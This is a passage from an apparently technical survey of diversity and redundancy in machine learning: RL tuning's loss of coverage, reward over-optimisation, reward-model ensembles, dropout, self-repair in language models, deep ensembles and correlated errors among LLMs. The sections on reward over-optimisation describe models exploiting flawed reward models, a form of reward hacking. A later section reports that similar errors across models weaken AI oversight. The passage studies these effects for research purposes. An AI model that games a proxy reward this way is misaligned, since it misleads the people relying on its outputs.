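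Zhou and Li then grouped the solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and looked at groups that the tuned model rarely tried. Without help, the model completed a solution from the chosen group in 1.8% of attempts. When they supplied the first number and operation, it did so in 21.2%. At step 50, the same help had produced a success rate of only 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them. In a second model, tuned with GRPO, supplying the beginning raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

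Asking the model to try other methods did not recover the missing solutions, but mixing the weights of some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing one-sample accuracy. On longer maths problems, Zhou and Li found that errors after the first step also became important, so starting a solution differently may help less there.

### Keeping answers varied

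Many methods try to stop this loss by preserving entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. The simplest adds a bonus to the objective:

objective = expected reward + λ × entropy

λ sets the size of the bonus, which rewards variety among wrong answers as much as among correct ones. Zhou reports single runs in which an entropy bonus and a KL penalty each recovered some coverage but lowered one-sample accuracy. These figures may not be independent evidence, because one of Zhou's other runs has exactly the scores that Yue and colleagues had published. Yue and colleagues found that a weak KL penalty left one-sample accuracy about the same but made coverage with 128 samples much worse.

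Raising the temperature after training also increases entropy, by making improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. Yue and colleagues raised a tuned model's temperature until its answers had about as much entropy as the starting model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so low entropy was only part of the cause.

Yuan and colleagues instead change how long the model trains and on which problems. Their reasoning follows from the formula for coverage. A small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

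k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With 256 samples, this rate is about 198 when p is 0.001 and almost zero when p is 0.125, so once a model solves a problem in one sample out of eight, more training on it can raise one-sample accuracy but can hardly increase coverage. The paper's method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives the most weight to problems with few or no correct samples and skips those that the model usually solves. The table compares it with a method that already puts more weight on discouraging wrong answers than on reinforcing correct ones. Each pair of figures gives one-sample accuracy, then coverage with 256 samples.

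| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% |
| 20 passes through the data | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% |
| 5 passes | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% |

Stopping after five passes preserved much of the coverage but lowered one-sample accuracy by two to three points. Gating preserved all of the coverage with a similar loss of accuracy. Both tests consist of maths and science problems, and all the models came from one starting model with 7 billion weights. *AGPO* (2026), which shares Yue and colleagues' view of tuning, also aims to improve one-sample accuracy while protecting coverage.

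The loss is common but not inevitable, and the order of training may also matter. Zhou and Li found that OLMo-3 gained accuracy without losing variety in its first calculations. Its developers had trained it on example answers, then on preferences, and then with checked rewards.

### When the reward is wrong

So far, the reward has come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. A reward model only predicts what people would prefer, and it gives some bad answers high scores. Tuning on those scores removes good alternatives and also moves probability towards the bad answers. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

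Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how over-optimisation develops. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised a language model against one of these imitations, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, although the imitation's score kept rising.

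They measured the distance d that the model had moved from its start as the square root of KL. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward R followed

R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are now constants fitted to the results. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. For this method,

R = d × (α − β × d) and d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

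The second curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it looks like this:

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | Gold reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave a higher peak, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of data.

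Independent, normally distributed noise doesn't by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus such noise, and both are centred on zero with equal variance. An answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3. The score exaggerates the improvement, but expected quality still rises as the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires something more, such as noise with a different distribution, or errors that grow on unusual answers.

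In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It slowed the model's drift from its starting point, but did not raise the gold reward the model reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that tune directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the exact equation. All these studies used a model instead of people to judge quality, so the point at which people would notice a decline is less certain.

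### Combining several reward models

Developers can train several reward models and use their disagreement as a warning. The general theory of ensembles applies here too, but the way the scores are combined matters a great deal. Suppose three reward models score four answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and good | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, but two models overrate it | 5, 3, −1 | 2.3 | −1 |
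| Unusual and very good | 5, 4, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bad, but all three overrate it | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Of the first two answers, averaging the scores would pick the bad one, while taking the lowest score would pick the good one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared averaging with two cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

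Ensembles can't correct errors that all their reward models share, as the last answer in the table shows. If all the models learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a long, bad answer. With no disagreement to penalise, every rule selects it. Length is a plausible source of such errors, because the study of direct alignment algorithms found that smaller models in particular relied too heavily on simple features like length.

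The lowest-score rule protects against overrated answers, but it can also remove good rare ones. The third answer is better than the first, but the reward models give it different scores because it is unusual, so the rule rejects it.

Training separate reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single network with three output layers and found that it reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate networks. This design reduces the compute an ensemble needs, but output layers that share a network can easily make the same mistake.

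### Voting over samples

A model can still produce a correct answer that the user may never see. A common way to use many samples is to return the most frequent final answer. This works well when the correct answer is the most common one, even if most samples are wrong. For example, if 40% of samples are correct and no single wrong answer exceeds 10%, a vote over 100 samples will almost always be right.

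The starting model solves the second problem from the earlier example with probability 0.05. Suppose it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.3. Among 100 samples, about five will be correct and about 30 will share the same mistake, so the vote will almost certainly return that mistake. Drawing more samples raises coverage but makes the vote even more likely to be wrong. The vote discards the correct minority answer, just as a vote among annotators discards a minority label.

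The starting model answers the first problem correctly half the time, so its majority vote there will be correct as long as its wrong answers vary. Its vote on the second problem is wrong. The tuned model also gets the first problem right and the second wrong, so both models score 0.5 by majority vote. A developer who compared them this way would not notice that the starting model can still sometimes solve the second problem.

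Yue and colleagues measured coverage because voting or selection by a reward model may miss a correct sample. A program that checks answers reliably would find the five correct ones. A reward model might find them too, but Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation when they chose the highest-scoring of many samples. Each additional sample could be the right answer, but it could also be a wrong one that the reward model overrates.

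## Redundancy inside one network: dropout and self-repair

A single network can hold alternatives internally when several of its units carry the same information. If pruning or other damage removes one of these units, the rest still pass the information on. Nobody has to choose between them, whereas sampling many answers helps only if someone can pick out the correct one. Developers can encourage this redundancy with dropout, a training method that silences units at random. Language models also develop some redundancy without dropout.

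### How dropout spreads information

Dropout changes each training step as follows:

1. Keep each unit with probability q, and set the outputs of the others to zero.
2. Divide the outputs of the remaining units by q.
3. Calculate the loss and adjust the weights as usual.
4. Choose a new random set of units for the next example.

After training, the whole network runs with no units missing and no division. Step 2 keeps the average signal the same during and after training. If q is 0.5, a unit with an output of 3 sends 6 to the next layer half the time during training and 0 the other half, which averages 3. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, instead multiplied the weights by q after training, and note that the two versions are equivalent with suitable training settings.

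Suppose q is 0.5 and a network needs a signal of 1 to recognise a beak. If one unit supplies the whole signal, it vanishes in half of the training steps. If four units each supply a quarter, it vanishes completely in only 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the steps. The signal also varies less around its average, because

variance = (1 − q) ÷ q × (sum of the squared contributions)

| Units sharing the signal | Steps in which it vanishes | Variance of the signal |
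|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

A missing or unsteady signal raises the loss, so training tends to share the feature among several units.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that dropout mainly stops units from depending on particular partners. The units need not become identical. The paper calls plain copies "a poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. It compares dropout's effect to splitting up a conspiracy. If each conspirator does their part 90% of the time, a plot that needs all 50 people succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If the same people form ten separate plots of five, at least one plot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

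### An average over thinned networks

Each random choice of units to drop leaves a smaller, "thinned" network. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ of these, or more than a million if n is 20, and they all share the same weights. Srivastava and colleagues therefore describe dropout as a way to train a huge number of networks and average their predictions with little computation. Running the whole network once approximates the average.

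This shortcut is only approximate. Suppose two units send +1 and −1 to a third, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In the whole network the total is 0, so the third unit outputs 0. With q at 0.5, the four equally likely thinned networks give it totals of 0, 2, −2 and 0. Its outputs are then 0, 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.5.

In practice the error can be small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the accuracy of one run of the whole network. Averaging more networks improved accuracy only slightly, well within the normal variation.

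Dropout also gives every thinned network equal weight, whereas a Bayesian average gives more weight to networks that fit the data better. On a small genetics dataset, an ordinary network scored (higher is better) 440, a network with dropout 567 and a Bayesian one 623.

### The original evidence and current use

Srivastava and colleagues reported lower error rates with dropout on every dataset they tried:

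| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Speech sounds | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Topics of news articles | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Some of the figures without dropout come from other researchers' networks, so not all of these comparisons isolate dropout's effect. A better-controlled test on MNIST used the same network throughout. With a limit on the size of its weights, the network had an error of 1.35%, and adding dropout reduced this to 1.05%.

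Dropout did not help with only 100 or 500 training digits, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. With more data, the benefit grew and then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. These results are all average error rates, so they don't show whether dropout helped on rare inputs.

Large language models mostly train on each text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) says that developers silenced half of the units in early networks but only 10% in language models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that the developers of the later LLaMA models report no dropout. Liu and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, with and without dropout. The models without it predicted new text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering.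 Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made results worse.

Dropout may still help when developers train a model on the same text more than once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested starting without dropout and increasing it with each further pass through the data. Good text is becoming scarce, so repetition is more common. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) both study ways to reduce the resulting overfitting, the second by showing the model many randomly altered versions of each text.

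Liu and colleagues also found a possible sign that dropout spreads facts through a network. MEND, a method that edits weights, was better at changing facts stored in BERT models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout had created several independent copies of each fact, so changing one left the others in place. However, a second editing method showed no difference, and they did not look for the copies directly.

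### Monte Carlo dropout

Developers can also leave dropout on after training, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. They run the same input through the network many times, then use the average of the results as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) justified the method by showing that dropout training approximates a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process.

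The spread of predictions across runs gives information that the average doesn't. Suppose ten runs on one photograph all give "cow" a probability of 0.6. On a second photograph, six runs give 0.99 and four give 0.015, which also averages 0.6. The thinned networks' outputs all indicate that the first photograph is ambiguous, but they differ widely on the second, perhaps because it is unlike the photographs in the training data. A developer could send the second photograph to a person to check.

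The spread depends partly on the developer's choice of q. With four equal contributions and fixed weights, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.17 when q is 0.9.

Agreement between thinned networks can also be misleading. They share weights and learn from the same data, so they may all rely on the same shortcut, such as the grass under the cows, and be confidently wrong. Networks trained separately for an ensemble don't share weights, but they can have the same problem.

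### Preparing a network for pruning

Since dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, developers can use it to prepare the network for pruning. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) introduces LayerDrop, which turns off whole layers during training so that developers can delete some of them later. *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (2019) concentrates dropout on the parts that pruning is most likely to remove, which encourages the network to rely on the others.

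Both methods still train for low average loss. A network could therefore learn to handle common inputs without certain layers but still depend on them for rare inputs. Testing the pruned network on rare groups would show whether this had happened.

### Self-repair without dropout

When researchers disable one component of a language model, other components often make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Many of the experiments involve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head adds its output to a running total, which the model finally converts into a logit for every possible next token. A higher logit means the token is more probable.

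McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different statement. When they disabled middle layers, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's preferred answer. Some later attention layers raised that logit more than before, and other layers that normally lowered it did so less.

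The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout might still strengthen it. It is unclear why a network would develop protection against damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes disrupt components, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

Self-repair also occurs on general text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used a million tokens to test individual heads in a model with 1 billion weights. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair. The measurements covered only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, so they provide little evidence about the other 98%.

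### Accounting for damage and repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage to a language model reaches its output. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, find the correct name and raise its logit. Gupta and colleagues silenced some of these heads and divided the result into

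H = D − R − B − N

- H is the harm, the amount by which the final score falls.
- D is the contribution that the silenced heads used to make.
- R is the release of suppression. Some heads normally lower the correct name's logit, and they lower it less when the retrieval signal is weaker.
- B is the backup response, the net change in what all the other components contribute.
- N is a correction for the model's final rescaling of its signals.

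In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads normally subtract 0.41 from the score. After Gupta and colleagues silenced ten retrieval heads, the suppressing heads subtracted only 0.09, which restored 0.32. The backup response added another 0.51 and rescaling about 0.14, for a total repair of about 0.97. In the smaller GPT-2 model, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair on the same task to two suppressing heads.

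### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They estimated how much a model's score would change after silencing heads that had contributed 0.5 logits to it. The model with 410 million weights made up the whole loss and ended 0.05 logits above its original score, while the model with 12 billion weights ended 0.38 logits below its original score.

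They then silenced enough retrieval heads to remove about 0.8 logits and tested the models on 2,000 new sentences:

| Model size (weights) | Removed (D) | Release (R) | Backup (B) | Rescaling (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
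| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that part of the decline occurs because smaller models raise the correct name's logit too far in their middle layers and then rely on suppression to correct it. Larger models would need less correction and so have less suppression to release. This explanation fits the smallest model, but the models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights repaired all the damage with almost no release. The backup response falls most sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights, from 0.75 to 0.18.

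The largest model still has working backups. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of its responding heads at their normal output, the harm rose by 0.30. Yet the net response of all its remaining attention heads, apart from the suppressing ones, was only 0.07. Opposing changes in other heads may cancel much of the backups' benefit, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

Quantising the retrieval heads to four bits gave a similar pattern. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in the OPT family. Repair showed no steady trend with model size when half of all the heads were pruned at random, but it declined with size when Gupta and colleagues chose pruning patterns that removed unusually many of the most important retrieval heads.

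These results may be compatible with the experiments on Wanda, even though pruning there clearly harmed a model with 7 billion weights and hardly affected one with 70 billion. Gupta and colleagues made the damage roughly equal before comparing the models. In practice, the same compression setting may do less damage to a larger model, which could more than make up for its weaker repair.

The harm was also too small to change many answers. The undamaged 12-billion-weight model gives the correct name an average lead of 4.3 logits, so a loss of 0.38 leaves a wide margin. All the sentences come from 30 templates for a single retrieval task, and the Pythia and OPT models are old. The experiments used one trained model per size, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. They also left the suppressing heads undamaged, which ordinary compression would also affect.

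### Is self-repair a reserve?

Self-repair looks as if a spare part switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts responsible are active all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights as these judged whether statements were true. Instead of simply silencing the one or two units that mattered most, they changed the strength λ of those units' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They found that the contribution of a later component was close to

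contribution = a + γ × λ

where a and γ are constants for that component. Suppose a is 0 and γ is −2. The component normally lowers the score of the correct answer by 2. When the main signal disappears, it stops doing so, which looks like a gain of 2. A spare part that switched on would instead stay at the same level until the signal became weak enough, then rise.

Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. Ahmad and colleagues selected components connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for a whole model. But if their account is right, some self-repair is only the removal of this opposition, and it can restore little more than the opposition was suppressing.

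Redundancy also makes important parts harder to identify with pruning scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds components whose importance appears only after the main components for a task are removed. If two parts can replace each other, removing either one does little harm, so both may get low scores. A pruning program that scores them separately could then remove both.

### Does redundancy protect rare inputs?

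None of these studies compares self-repair on rare and common inputs. There are reasons to expect self-repair to protect rare inputs less, at least when units are limited.

Suppose a layer has 20 units to divide between two features, one present in 99% of inputs and the other in the remaining 1%. In a simple linear network with q at 0.5, the average training loss on inputs with a given feature is proportional to 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the number of units that carry it. The total loss is lowest with 19 units for the common feature and one for the rare feature. With this split, dropout removes the rare feature in half of the training steps but almost never removes the common one. Real units often serve several features at once, so a rare disease that shares features with a common one may also share its redundancy.

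Experiments on memorisation give similar results. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) finds that a small set of units, which may be spread over several layers, often determines whether a network remembers an example. It also introduces a form of dropout that keeps some units always active and activates others only for particular training examples, which confines memorisation to the second group. Silencing those units after training reduced accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 training images from 99% to 3%, with little effect on correctly labelled ones. The correctly labelled images that the network got wrong were atypical or ambiguous. Because this method deliberately concentrates memorised examples, ordinary networks may lose fewer of them when a few units fail.

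Even if self-repair were equally strong for every answer, damage could still overturn correct answers with small margins over their closest rivals. If damage lowers a correct answer by 2 logits relative to its closest rival and self-repair restores 70% of that, the answer still loses 0.6 logits, enough to overturn it if it began 0.5 ahead. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, rare answers survived less often even with any self-repair in the models, but this does not show whether those answers had weaker backups or only smaller margins.

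## How ensembles use disagreement, and when it fails

The models in an ensemble usually come from separate training runs, unlike the backup units inside one network. If the models make different mistakes, some cancel out when their predictions are combined. When the predictions are numbers, the amount of disagreement between the models exactly determines the size of this benefit.

### How averaging cancels errors

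Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the formula. Let y be the true value, v_i the prediction of network i, and v̄ the average prediction. Each network's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

v_i − y = (v_i − v̄) + (v̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(v_i − y)² = (v_i − v̄)² + (v̄ − y)² + 2 × (v_i − v̄) × (v̄ − y)

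The next step is to average this over all the networks. The last term disappears, because distances from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity, is the average of (v_i − v̄)². Suppose the true value is 10 and three networks predict 8, 11 and 14:

| Network | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
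|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| Average | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The average prediction is 11, and its squared error is 7 − 6 = 1.

Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than its members' average squared error. It can still be higher than the best member's. Here the ensemble only ties with B. If B had predicted exactly 10, the ensemble would have predicted 10.67 and done worse than B.

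The formula also shows that the average squared error must be at least as large as the spread, because the ensemble's squared error can't be negative. A developer can measure the spread without knowing the true value, and a large spread always means that some of the networks are badly wrong. But the networks can also be wrong when the spread is small. If all three predict 14, the spread is zero and the squared error is 16.

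Krogh and Vedelsby used how much networks disagreed to choose training examples. They trained five networks to learn a simple function with sudden jumps. Each new example was the input, out of 800 random ones, on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned the function better this way than from examples chosen at random.

### Votes on common and rare inputs

Classifiers often combine their labels by majority vote, and the formula for squared error doesn't apply to votes. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of one another. The vote is wrong if at least two of them are wrong, assuming there are only two labels. The probability of this is

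3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote is therefore wrong on 2.8% of inputs. If the three classifiers were identical, they would always be wrong together and the vote would be wrong on 10%.

Voting helps only when each classifier is more likely to be right than wrong. This may not be true of rare inputs. Suppose that rare inputs make up 1% of the total, and that each classifier independently gets 95% of the common inputs and 40% of the rare ones right:

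| Classifiers voting | Accuracy on common inputs | Accuracy on rare inputs | Accuracy on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 40.0% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 35.2% | 98.6% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 21.3% | 99.2% |

Each added classifier raises the ensemble's aggregate score but makes it less accurate on rare inputs. A single classifier would have labelled almost twice as many rare inputs correctly as 15 classifiers voting together.

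Averaging probabilities can avoid some of these errors. If one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.4, the average is 0.58, so the ensemble is right even though a majority vote would have been wrong. This works only if the mistaken classifiers are unsure. If they had each given the correct label 0.1, the average would have been 0.38.

### Deep ensembles

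Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a simple method for building an ensemble of neural networks:

1. Create several networks of the same design (five by default), each with different random starting weights.
2. Train each network separately on all the training data, in a different random order.
3. Average the probabilities that the networks give to each label.

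An optional extra step also trains the networks on inputs with small changes that raise the loss.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own random sample of the training data, a traditional method called bagging, but this made the results worse. Each sample repeats some examples and contains only about 63% of the distinct ones. This could be especially harmful for rare kinds of input. If the training data contains only one example of a kind, there is about a 26% chance that at least three of the five networks are never trained on it.

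Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested ensembles of ten networks under distribution shift. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five levels of strength. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident in each of its answers to 100 images and gets 70 right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points.

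The ensembles were more accurate on distorted images than the other methods, including single networks and Monte Carlo dropout. Calibration was similar across methods when the distortion was mild, but the ensembles were the best calibrated when it was strong. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although larger ensembles, of up to 50, improved on this. Temperature scaling, which takes less computation and adjusts a single network's confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary images, became less reliable as the distortion increased.

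Ensembles did not perform best on every test. Ovadia and colleagues tested models on handwritten digits that had been rotated or moved. When the changes were large, a Bayesian method that learns a range of values for each weight gave the best probabilities, but it was the least accurate method on unaltered digits.

These experiments distorted whole test sets, so they don't show whether ensembles help with rare kinds of image. They do suggest a partial remedy for the variation D'Amour and colleagues found between equally accurate networks, because a developer who averages several networks depends less on one random seed. But averaging can't help if every network ignored the same rule, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

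### Larger networks and forced diversity

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in their single networks. The larger networks did no better under medium or strong distortion. However, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe and colleagues, 2022) argues that one larger network can match an ensemble. Both findings could be right if matching an ensemble takes a much larger network than Ovadia and colleagues tried.

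Negative correlation learning trains an ensemble's members to disagree more, and *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that it makes use of the formula for squared error. Extra disagreement helps only if it raises the spread by more than it raises the members' average squared error. In the earlier example, if A predicted 5 instead of 8 and C predicted 17 instead of 14, the spread would rise from 6 to 24, but the average squared error would also rise by 18, from 7 to 25. The ensemble's squared error would stay at 1.

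In classification, more diversity can worsen an ensemble's performance. Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, examined nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks. Encouraging diversity is known to help ensembles of small models, but it often harmed ensembles of large ones, and discouraging it often did no harm. Even mixing different network designs, which need not weaken any member, meant forgoing other improvements. Abe suggests that developers may do better to combine more powerful networks, even if these are less diverse.

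A likely reason is that strong networks are already right about most inputs, so they can disagree more only if some of them get worse. If three networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.98 and training pushes one of them down to 0.5, the average falls to 0.82. Diversity might still help on a rare input that all the strong networks get wrong, but only if one of the diverse networks is right, and training it to disagree doesn't ensure that.

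### Programs that fail together

The 2.8% error rate depends on the classifiers failing independently. Software engineers tested a similar assumption long before deep ensembles existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

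Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on another million inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

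About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one task, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual faults more easily than common ones.

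In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, using five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

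Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. Using another programming language often made no difference. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

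Voting still reduced the average number of failures. When Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs, the average was 131 failures for a group, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting protects well against a single very faulty program, because two better programs can outvote it. But it can't remove an error that two members of the group share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

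Shared failures are difficult to rule out by testing. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 10,000, they will fail together on one in 100 million. Confirming that rate directly would take hundreds of millions of tests. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

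### Shared errors among language models

Language models also make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions in two large collections:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected from random choice |
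|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

Part of this agreement may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to agree on an answer that the test counts as an error. Accurate models make few other errors, so a faulty key would affect their measured agreement most. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and would probably mislead people too.

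Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues report that as models have become more capable, their mistakes have become more similar.

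Shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. A common estimate of the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth is

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 3.3. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this formula to repeated answers from one model in a mathematics competition. Telling the model to use a different strategy for each attempt seems an obvious way to reduce the correlation, but the study found that it did not work.

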